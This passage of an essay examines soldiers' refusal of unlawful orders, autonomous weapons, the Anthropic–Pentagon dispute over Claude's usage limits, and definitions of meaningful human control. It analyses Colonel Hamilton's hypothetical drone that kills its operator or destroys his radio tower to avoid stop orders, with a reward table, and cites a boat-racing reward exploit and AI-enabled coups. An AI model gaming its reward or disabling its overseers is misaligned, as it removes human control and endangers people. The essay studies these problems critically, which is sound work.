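*The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) compared 38 first-year officer cadets in Belgium with 39 civilian students. The civilians' sense of agency fell when they acted under orders. The cadets' sense of agency was already weak when they chose freely, so orders did not reduce it further. A second experiment compared 28 first-year cadets, 27 privates and 30 senior cadets with about five years of training. The privates resembled the first-year cadets, but the senior cadets had a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely, much like the civilians.

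Caspar and colleagues suggest that training officers to be accountable may restore the sense of agency that military life first weakens. This is possible, but they compared different people at one time rather than following the same people through training. The senior cadets' sense of agency also fell under orders, to a level not reliably different from that of the privates. If the measure is right, officer training helped mainly when the cadets were not under orders. The brain recordings are more encouraging, because the senior cadets responded more strongly than the others to the tone that followed an ordered action. Hardly anyone disobeyed, so the researchers could not test whether a stronger sense of agency makes refusal more likely.

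Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025) had to encourage refusal in a later brain-scanning experiment, reported in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*. Nobody had disobeyed in pilot studies, because participants thought disobeying would spoil the experiment. The researchers therefore told participants explicitly that they did not have to follow the instructions. They also used an actor as the victim, who received a shock too weak to hurt but strong enough to make the hand twitch.

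With that permission, 53 officer cadets and 56 civilians together refused about 40 percent of orders to give a shock. Every cadet refused at least once, and six refused more than 90 percent of the time. Cadets refused somewhat less often than civilians, but five civilians and no cadets repeatedly gave shocks when ordered not to. Cadets with a stronger sense of agency tended to refuse more, although the correlation cannot show which caused which.

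The comparison between cadets and civilians has a small flaw. Civilians kept the five cents they earned for each shock, but cadets could not accept the money and gave it to a charity of their choice, so they had a slightly better excuse for pressing the button. A more important limit is that the experimenter had told everyone they were free to disobey, which a commander in battle is unlikely to do.

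### What troops expect they would refuse

In June 2025, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty American troops about unlawful orders. Only 9 percent said they would obey any order, another 9 percent did not know, and 2 percent had no comment (*4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders*, The Conversation, 2025). UMass Amherst (2025) bases its claim that four in five troops understand their duty to disobey illegal orders on the remaining 80 percent. When asked to describe orders they would disobey, 26 percent mentioned, unprompted, harming civilians.

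Far fewer troops said they would disobey when the researchers described a particular order. Only between a third and a half said they would disobey an order to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. Their answers also depended on what they had just been asked or told. Of the troops who got the nuclear question first, 69 percent said they would obey, compared with 56 percent of those who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey. If the two groups were about the same size, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised the share willing to disobey such an order by 8 percentage points.

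In a separate survey that month, the same laboratory asked 750 veterans and active-duty personnel whether they would comply with an order for a nuclear attack on a city. According to UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority*, 44 percent would comply, 42 percent would refuse and 14 percent chose "other". Some of the last group said it would depend on whether an enemy had used nuclear weapons first, and one expected to "become violently ill". Fewer people may have said they would comply because they could choose "other", or because veterans no longer risk a court-martial.

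Survey respondents don't risk angering a superior by refusing, so the real rate of refusal is probably lower. In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Charli Carpenter, who directs the surveys, says whether troops would actually disobey is "a murkier question". But soldiers given a real order would also face real victims and perhaps see comrades object, and either could make them more willing to refuse. The criminologist Eva Whitehead, whose research is cited in The Conversation, studied actual cases of troops disobeying illegal orders and found that when some disobey, others find it easier to do the same.

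### How many people have to refuse

How much a refusal achieves depends heavily on whether the commander can proceed without the person who refuses. Savitsky could not easily ignore an officer of Arkhipov's standing in the same submarine. The Chinese authorities had many generals to choose from, so they replaced Xu and used his army anyway.

American land-based missiles are an extreme case. Five crews of two officers control each squadron, and any two crews can launch all of the squadron's missiles. To stop a launch, at least four crews have to fail to turn their keys. If each officer has a one in ten chance of refusing, independently of the others, a crew fails to act 19 percent of the time, because it needs both its officers. But the chance that at least four crews fail is only about half of one percent. Even if four officers in ten refused, close to the share in the second survey, the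 launch would still go ahead about six times in ten.

Officers would not decide fully independently, since they have the same training and receive the same order. If the order were plainly insane, many might refuse at once. But crews sit in bunkers miles apart, where they cannot see anyone else refuse, and the Air Force designed the system to work even if some crews do not respond.

Refusal is therefore too rare and uneven to be an armed force's main protection against a criminal order or a false alarm. But it has saved lives, as when Hugh Thompson landed his helicopter at My Lai, and one person's refusal can be enough if the attack cannot easily go ahead without them. Armed forces could probably get more refusals when they need them by telling people beforehand that they may have to refuse. Such warnings changed what Belgian cadets did in a scanner and what American troops said in a survey,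 but nobody has tested them in combat.

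## Whether autonomous weapons repeat the problem of the unresponsive soldier

An American missile officer who doubts a launch order can leave his key unturned. An autonomous weapon needs someone to activate it, but after that nobody has to agree to any of its attacks. It is tempting to compare such a weapon with the kinds of soldier that armies try to keep out of the field. The argument goes like this:

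1. A fully autonomous weapon attacks without reluctance.
2. It carries out any activation order, lawful or not.
3. Once someone has activated it, it may be beyond recall.
4. So it combines the failures of a soldier whom nobody can stop and a soldier who never refuses.

An army that would not knowingly arm either soldier would seem to have the same reason not to use the weapon.

A soldier seldom both obeys blindly and ignores orders to stop. A berserk soldier ignores his sergeant, but a blindly obedient one stops when his sergeant tells him to. An autonomous weapon can have both faults. Its crew gives it instructions on the ground, where nothing interferes, but a stop order may have to reach it by radio over enemy territory, where interference could block it.

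### Reluctance, orders and recall

Autonomous weapons feel no reluctance, but neither does a hand grenade, so the lack matters only when software takes over the judgment that the person throwing the grenade would have made. Even then, something other than reluctance might serve the same purpose. The soldier on the night raid needed his second of hesitation because it let him see that the figure in the doorway was a boy with a torch. A programmer could make a weapon wait for two more sensor readings before it fires. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who has defended research on such weapons, adds that a robot can wait longer than a soldier because no one dies if the enemy shoots it first. But waiting helps only if the sensors can distinguish the boy from an enemy fighter, and a weapon that searches for heat and movement will detect both in the boy however long it waits.

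The claim about activation orders is true of a weapon like the Harpy, which flies at any radar of the type its crew has programmed, whether or not the order to launch was lawful. But a commander gives that order to people who can refuse, and autonomy can reduce how many of them he needs. Suppose he wants to attack a village and needs ten soldiers, each with a one in ten chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that none of them refuses is about 35 percent. If one soldier can send ten drones instead, the chance that he doesn't refuse is 90 percent. Real commanders can replace a soldier who refuses, so the true difference is smaller, but autonomy still makes it less likely that refusals will stop the attack.

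Weapons differ in whether anyone can recall them. Nobody can recall a bullet or a shell, but they land so soon that the situation seldom changes first. A loitering munition may search for hours, long enough for a bus that was carrying troops to go back to carrying civilians. Designers can add a recall signal, a geographic boundary and a time limit, though an enemy may jam the signal. The argument is therefore strong against a weapon that searches a wide area for a long time without a working radio link, but weak against a ship's gun whose operator can switch it off immediately.

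Another weakness of the comparison is that copies of a weapon, unlike soldiers, are all alike. Some officers with the same orders as the policemen at Kafr Qasim let villagers go home. If Major Malinki had programmed a machine to enforce the curfew and put a copy in each village, there would probably have been a massacre in every one. But engineers who find a fault in one copy can correct all of them, and they can test the software beforehand in thousands of simulated curfews, which no army can do with a platoon.

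### Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that killed its operator. This was a thought experiment, though many news outlets reported it as an actual test. Hamilton later said that he had misspoken, that the idea came from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

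The story is therefore no evidence of what any drone has done, but its mechanism is plausible. In the story, the drone earns points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, and the operator sometimes tells it to leave one alone. In *reinforcement learning*, or training by reward, software tries many courses of action in simulation, and the training adjusts it towards whatever scored best. If there are ten sites worth 10 points each, the operator forbids three of the attacks, and obeying him earns nothing, then an obedient drone can score only 70 of the 100 possible points.

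| What the drone does | Points for kills only | Points if killing the operator costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Spares the three forbidden sites | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator, then destroys all ten sites | 100 | 50 |
| Destroys the operator's radio tower, then all ten sites | 100 | 100 |

In Hamilton's story the trainers added a penalty for killing the operator, and the drone then attacked the tower. The trainers could also reward the drone for obeying a stop order, but the right amount is hard to set. If each obeyed order earns 5 points, obedience earns 85 in total, while destroying the tower still earns 100. At 12 points, a forbidden target is worth more than a permitted one, so training might favour aiming at schools to receive stop orders. At exactly 10 points, the drone scores the same either way, so nothing in the training favours leaving the tower alone. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues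 studied the general problem in *Corrigibility* (2015) and found no formula that met all their requirements.

A better solution is to require a coded approval from the operator before the drone can fire, instead of letting it fire unless the operator objects. Destroying the tower would then prevent the drone from earning any points. But this requirement puts a person in the loop, so the weapon is no longer fully autonomous.

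The mechanism also requires a drone that learns by trial and error, in a simulation that includes the operator and the tower and lets the drone attack them. A missile that homes in on a radar signal could not develop this fault. But software trained by reward does exploit badly chosen scores. In 2016 OpenAI reported that a program trained on a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race.

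Armies have made a similar mistake with people. American commanders in Vietnam judged units partly by how many enemies they killed. During a 1968–69 operation in the Mekong Delta, the 9th Infantry Division reported nearly 11,000 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, which suggests that many of the dead were civilians. The soldiers did not have to be berserk for this to happen, because their superiors rewarded killing and gave little credit for restraint.

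### Real soldiers as the standard

The parallel assumes that a normal soldier will hesitate or refuse when he should. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, objects that critics imagine someone who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his anger, and that no such person exists. He cites decades of psychological research on how bias, fear and physical limits distort decisions, especially in combat. He thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers "ever have or ever will".

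Arkin makes a similar argument. He has cited the misconduct that American troops in Iraq admitted to in the 2006 survey. He points out that designers can build robots "without emotions that cloud their judgment"; a drone does not lash out in rage when another drone crashes beside it.

Critics and supporters should compare autonomous weapons with soldiers according to how both actually perform. Heller's claim is a forecast, and a weapon that does well in tests can do badly where civilian vehicles far outnumber military ones. Suppose a valley contains 10 army trucks and 990 civilian ones, and a weapon recognises 95 percent of the army trucks but mistakes 1 percent of the civilian trucks for army ones. It would attack nine or ten army trucks and about ten civilian ones, so roughly half its attacks would hit civilians. A soldier could make the same mistakes at first, but he would probably become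 suspicious after finding civilian cargo in the wrecks.

Heller also thinks critics overrate compassion. He argues that soldiers do not need it to comply with the law, that stress and anger do more harm in combat than compassion does good, and that compassion sometimes leads to bad outcomes. But the law only sets a minimum. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, once chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a parapet and holding up his trousers with both hands. The law would have let Orwell shoot, and an autonomous weapon could have killed the man while complying fully with the law.

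### Killing without passion

Autonomous weapons' lack of rage may be less of an advantage than Heller and Arkin suppose. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, accept that soldiers have murdered out of fury and fear, but they argue that some of the most destructive violence in history was cold and systematic. One of their examples is the Second Boer War, in which British forces under Herbert Kitchener swept the countryside in drives organised like a sporting shoot. The British measured success by a weekly "bag" of guerrillas and removed women and children along with anything else that could sustain the enemy.

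Renic and Schwarz find two dangers in killing of this kind. It sorts people into fixed categories, so a victim has no chance to show that he is in the wrong one. It also spreads responsibility so widely that the people involved stop exercising moral judgment. Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons inherently do both.

The Boer War supports only part of this, since human soldiers carried out the drives and their presence did not prevent the harm. The Australian special forces who allegedly shot prisoners in Afghanistan were not in a rage either. These cases show that removing anger would leave an important cause of atrocities in place, but not that an autonomous weapon would add to it. That would depend on who set the categories and how carefully.

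Heller also argues that these weapons "do not 'decide' at all", because they execute targeting rules that people have programmed into them. On his view, the person who determined what kinds of target the weapon attacks has made the decision to kill. Renic and Schwarz have a stronger reply to this argument, which they call true but incomplete because engineers train AI systems as well as program them. A programmer who sets a missile to home in on one radar frequency knows the rule it will follow. Engineers who train software on a million pictures of trucks know the pictures and can measure the error rate, but they may not know which features the software relies on. A commander who activates that weapon may therefore not know how it identifies a target, like a captain who sends out a soldier without asking him what he thinks an enemy looks like.

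The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects even to autonomous weapons that make few mistakes. In a passage that Heller quotes, he calls them evil in themselves because they violate "respect for the humanity of our enemies". In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow argues that a combatant owes his enemy some recognition as a person even while trying to kill him, and that a robot cannot give it. He admits that the argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If people do the killing and the robot is only their means, as Heller holds, it is harder to say why using a robot is less respectful than firing a shell at map coordinates. Sparrow then has to rely on convention, which makes some acts insulting because people see them that way. Many people do see killing by machine as insulting, but fewer might if such weapons became familiar.

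### Weapons that refuse

Arkin's own solution to blind obedience is a weapon that can decline to fire. Its *ethical governor* sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. The governor first checks each proposed attack against prohibitions taken from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if it violates any of them. It then checks that the mission's orders call for force against this target. Finally, it estimates the damage from each available weapon and way of attacking, and picks the least harmful option that would still achieve the attack's purpose. If every option would cause too much harm, it blocks the attack.

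In a simulation that Arkin and his colleagues published in 2009, a drone found enemy fighters gathered at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because they were in a cemetery. The scene was based on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, when American forces held back for the same reason. The simulation skipped the hardest part, identifying the cemetery and the fighters, because the programmers had already labelled both. A governor does not make these identifications itself, and it can only enforce a rule if they are correct.

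Grimal and Pollard also ask whether robots should refuse orders. They propose "robot rules of engagement", a series of checks after which a machine could disobey an order that breaks the law. They compare this to an aircraft's anti-stall mechanism, a welcome safeguard that corrects a pilot's mistake. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 make the comparison less reassuring. In each, a faulty sensor reading led an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to pull it up. The two crashes killed 346 people.

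Software could probably recognise some unlawful orders, such as an order to bomb a hospital on a list of protected sites. Judge Halevy's black flag test would be much harder to program, because it depends on what would revolt a decent person. Malinki's order at Kafr Qasim looked like a routine curfew with a harsh penalty. It was monstrous because the villagers could not have known about the curfew, and a database would probably not include that fact.

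### Coups and the problem of control

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives another reason to want machines that can refuse. People who seize power by force have always needed soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders, as regiments in Petrograd did when they mutinied in 1917. Military robots that obeyed one leader would remove this check.

The danger is mostly in the future, because no government could yet hold a capital with machines alone. Automation could prevent some coups, since many begin with officers persuading their troops to follow them, and a general without the codes could not use robots this way. But the few people who control the software would replace thousands of soldiers as the check on power.

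Designers could train autonomous weapons to refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. But a weapon that can refuse its commander is in one sense less under human control. If a captain orders an attack and the drone refuses, engineers who worked on it months earlier have overruled the only officer on the scene. The captain may be a criminal, or he may know something the engineers never considered. A refusal rule strong enough to stop a dictator could also stop an elected government that has to put down a real rebellion. Germany's government faced such a refusal in 1920, when General von Seeckt would not send the army against the rebels.

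One compromise is to let a weapon refuse to attack but never refuse to stop. Its errors would then be failures to attack, which are usually safer, though not for the crew of a ship whose air-defence gun misidentifies an incoming missile as an airliner and holds fire. Designers could let two officers acting together override a refusal. This would protect people against one murderous captain, but not if two officers conspired.

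### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

The companies that supply the technology can refuse too. The American company Anthropic makes Claude, an AI model that works mainly with language but can also use other software to carry out tasks. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

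Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He wrote that the company based its limits on its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the military's expertise. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access it wanted. He had already offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

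Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's representatives on 24 February. He called their concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February to provide Claude without the restrictions, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. President Trump accused it of trying to make the military obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology.

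The government uses a supply chain designation to exclude products that it thinks could expose it to sabotage or spying. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate laws. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department.

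Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the designation challenged in California was unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, and that it had no real basis for fearing sabotage. The company could not access Claude once the Pentagon installed it, and could not enforce its usage policy by technical means. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

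The appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to do certain things, even if the company's intentions are good. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law required malicious intent, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

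According to Steptoe, the Pentagon mainly feared that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The same objection is made to weapons that can refuse a commander, though Claude is not itself a weapon. The government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If so, that first example is weak, because according to Lin's order, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

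Refusing in the middle of an operation is also very different from refusing in contract talks. Anthropic told the Pentagon months in advance what it would not allow, which gave the Pentagon time to find another supplier. Siding with the government, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier who reserves control over lawful uses still creates "operational uncertainty". This is a good reason not to buy from that supplier, but a weaker reason to forbid contractors from using its product in tasks that neither restriction covers. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But Lin reports that the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, so unpredictability alone does not set Anthropic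 apart.

Anthropic's refusal only loosely resembles a soldier's, because a company, unlike a soldier, can normally turn down lawful work. Anthropic was also replaceable, like General Xu in 1989, so its refusal alone could not keep the Pentagon from building autonomous weapons. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026) argues that the company's red line ignores the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous uses of AI.

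On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

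For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but a permanent injunction from the California court still blocks the other designation, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. In a 20 November interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, still complained that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much more than the two uses named in Lin's order. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities."

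## What "meaningful human control" means

A drone that refuses its captain's order is out of his control, but the engineers who trained it to refuse may say it is still under theirs. Anyone who demands human control over weapons has to specify who must control what, and how closely. The best-known version of this demand is for *meaningful human control*, which means that people keep real, not merely formal, control over the use of force. Several groups have tried to define the term precisely since 2013, and they disagree about how it applies to some ordinary weapons.

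### A British promise and its gap

The phrase comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the group compared a minister's promise to Parliament that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control" with a 2011 Ministry of Defence paper on unmanned aircraft. The paper described an aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports to a supervisor, who authorises any attack. The ministry wrote that letting the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be entirely legal if the control system assessed the rules of war appropriately.

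The promise and the paper are consistent if human control only means that somebody set up the mission. Article 36 observed that nobody envisages a weapon that operates without a person setting some of its parameters, so a promise of control in this sense would not rule out any weapon. The group added the word "meaningful" to require more control than that.

It named three requirements. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why this object was suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. Second, a human operator must start the attack with a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements apply to each attack. One attack may include several objects, but control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out a series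 of attacks that each need fresh consideration.

*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people had begun to use the phrase "meaningful human control" without the words "over individual attacks". Someone who asks only for control over a weapon might be satisfied with a good off switch, even if the weapon has already attacked several times before anyone uses it.

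Critics have mostly complained that "meaningful" is vague. Article 36 (2016) replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open, and that the word is a placeholder until governments define what they want. This is a fair answer to people who prefer another adjective, but in giving it Article 36 concedes that an engineer or an officer cannot work out what to do from the phrase alone.

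### What the operator must know and be able to do

For a meeting of diplomats in Geneva in April 2016, Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, supplied more detail. Heather Roff is a political scientist and Richard Moyes runs Article 36. They start from two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control either. Their key elements of human control are:

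1. predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
2. accurate information for the user on the outcome sought, the operation and function of the technology, and the context of use;
3. timely human action and a potential for timely intervention;
4. accountability to a certain standard.

A weapon's predictability depends on its surroundings as well as on the machine itself. A weapon that reliably attacks anything with the heat pattern of a tank is predictable in a desert full of tanks, but less so in a town where delivery vans also have hot engines. Article 36 adds that in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer flight always mean less control, because more can happen that the commander did not foresee. Cook (2019), who was a US Air Force lawyer, takes a similar view in *Taming Killer Robots*. He considers meaningful human control useless as a standard without further refinement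 and proposes to test each weapon for time, geography and "discernment".

Roff and Moyes require human control over individual attacks because the law of war applies to individual attacks. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions, but does not fix how large an attack can be. Suppose a general sends a swarm of drones to destroy every tank in a province over the next month. If that counts as one attack, a single legal judgment at headquarters covers hundreds of strikes in places nobody has looked at. Roff and Moyes want the requirement of human control to prevent such a broad definition of an attack. On their account, a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to, and that person must be close enough to the fighting to judge that attack.

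*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, starts from the weapons armies already use. It identifies three components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they are acting lawfully. Third, designers have tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, well enough for effective control.

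This list contains no general requirement that somebody be able to stop the weapon after launch. The omission is understandable, because such a requirement would also rule out bows and arrows, so it would not help much to identify what is new in autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Scharre think a fighter pilot has meaningful control even when he has a few seconds to fire at an aircraft he can't see and relies entirely on sensors and computers.

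Horowitz and Scharre also identify a disagreement about what the phrase is for. Some people see it as a design principle that helps armed forces obey existing law. Others would make it a new rule, so that a weapon could be illegal for lack of control even if it complied with every other rule of war. Horowitz and Scharre ask what such a rule would add, and find three concerns in its supporters' writings. Supporters worry that nobody may be accountable if a weapon malfunctions and hits the wrong people. They believe people should remain morally responsible for killing, even if a machine could make the legal calculation. They also worry that a faulty autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets before anyone corrects it. Horowitz and Scharre lean towards the first view, and CNAS (2015) told diplomats in Geneva that the three components describe present practice without settling whether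 the concept is necessary.

### Tracking and tracing

Both lists set out what people should have, but they don't explain why having those things amounts to control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, look for an explanation in the debate about free will. They adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when a person is morally responsible for an action. According to the summary in Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the action has to come from a mechanism that recognises and responds to reasons, especially strong ones, and the person has to own that mechanism. A man who eats a sandwich out of hunger is responding to reasons, because he would put it down if someone told him it was poisoned, whereas a man with an irresistible compulsion to eat would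 carry on.

From this the two philosophers derive two conditions, both of which a system must meet to stay under meaningful human control.

*Tracking* requires that the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its environment.

*Tracing* requires that people can always trace the outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them accountable for what it does, so formally naming someone as responsible is not enough.

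The tracking condition requires a weapon to respond to human reasons, which come from stop orders and the law, and to new facts, just as a responsive soldier does. A berserk soldier fails because he responds to neither. A blindly obedient soldier fails because he responds to his commander's wishes but not to the family he finds in the house. The human reasons must also be moral. A machine that enforced Major Malinki's curfew at Kafr Qasim exactly as he wanted would have tracked his wishes but ignored every good reason to spare the villagers.

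A soldier alone at a checkpoint has to recognise a surrender himself, but a drone doesn't have to if an operator is watching, sees the raised hands and can divert it. Tracking is then a property of the drone and the operator together, and they can lose it in mid-flight if the radio fails. After that, the drone has only its software. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, gives a reason to expect little from that software. She argues in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* that military rules, unlike algorithmic ones, always require interpretation. "Do not fire on people who are surrendering" is a short rule, but no list of arm positions covers everything a frightened man might do to show that he has given up.

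Tracing can fail even when many people were involved. The engineers may know how often the software mistakes a van for an armoured car, and the commander may know that the village holds a market on Thursdays, while nobody knows both. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes the purpose of the concept as avoiding *responsibility gaps*, situations in which no moral agent is responsible. Splitting the knowledge among several people can easily create such a gap.

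### Judgment, oversight, command and responsibility

Suppose a captain has approved an attack on an army truck, and a child climbs into it while the drone is on its way. A lieutenant watching the video sees the child and concludes that the drone must not strike. She has exercised judgment, but if she can't divert the drone, watching is the only oversight she has. A corporal in the next room can divert it, but he has very little control because he isn't looking at the video and knows of no reason to intervene. The captain commands both of them, and investigators may hold him responsible for the child's death even if he was asleep when it happened.

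Meaningful control requires that someone's judgment can affect what the weapon does in time. The lieutenant and the corporal would together have meaningful control if the lieutenant could shout to the corporal.

Promising to punish an officer if a weapon kills the wrong people is a poor substitute for controlling the weapon, because punishment comes only after the deaths. Roff and Moyes also point out a legal difficulty. Commanders can be held responsible for negligently failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes only if they had "effective control" over those subordinates. An army that gives up control may therefore also weaken the legal case against anyone it hoped to blame.

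Soldiers and campaigners also use the word "control" differently. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian military doctrine, in which command consists of responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability. In that doctrine, control is a narrower authority over part of what subordinates do, and concerns how they carry out orders. An officer may therefore think campaigners are asking for micromanagement, when they mostly want someone to be able to prevent an unlawful attack.

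### Command instead of control

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof had earlier questioned whether the debate matched how armed forces work. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof (2019) writes that meaningful human control is intuitively appealing but "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". She argues that armed forces distribute control across the whole process of choosing and attacking a target. By the time a gun crew fires at a house 12 kilometres away, analysts, planners and a commander have already made most of the decisions, so an account that covers only the person who pulls the trigger leaves out nearly all the human control.

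Hepworth and colleagues go further and want to replace control with command. They apply mission command to machines, so a commander would give a weapon a purpose and limits and let it choose the method. One reason is that an enemy can jam a radio link, so a weapon that depends on constant supervision will fail when the army needs it most. Another is that making a machine wait for a person defeats the purpose of buying one that reacts in milliseconds. They also see a contradiction in building autonomous systems and then forbidding them to act autonomously.

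Their main illustration is a fictional robot vehicle that takes an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander tells it to stay concealed, and to send him a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle is in a radio dead zone, so its message asking for guidance doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, because the commander's overall purpose was to save the soldier. When the message arrives, he approves the detour.

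This is sensible for an ambulance, since waiting beside a tree could kill the patient, but it would be alarming in a weapon. Suppose a commander has limited an armed drone to one valley to stop a column of tanks. The drone loses contact, detects similar vehicles just beyond the ridge and attacks them because that serves his purpose. If they turn out to be a refugee convoy with tractors, his later disapproval cannot undo the attack. The limit matters most when the drone cannot reach anyone to confirm it, but the reasoning in the story relaxes the limit in exactly that situation.

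Those who defend control reply that the requirement becomes meaningless if command alone satisfies it. Every autonomous weapon has a commander somewhere who wanted the enemy defeated, just as every weapon has somebody who set its parameters. Roff and Moyes had already argued in 2016 that orders at the operational or strategic level, far above the individual attack, do not show control over it. They also doubted that an army can subordinate a machine as it does a soldier, because a machine is not a moral or legal agent. A lieutenant who receives a vague order can ask what it means, object to it, and go to prison for abusing it. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not extend to machines. They would secure accountability through the norms and controls of the whole military unit, which might work for a unit of people but leaves it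 unclear which of them is accountable for a particular strike.

The reply is convincing against using command in place of control, but less so against using it alongside control. A commander who confines a weapon to ten minutes over a stretch of empty sea has more control than a clerk who approves every strike without looking. S. Kate Devitt, who coined the term, had something closer to this in mind. As Hepworth and colleagues describe her 2023 proposal, people would write directives in advance that permit actions within clear limits in particular scenarios, much as patients leave instructions for their doctors. Such directives are a form of control if the limits still hold when the weapon loses radio contact.

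### Four cases

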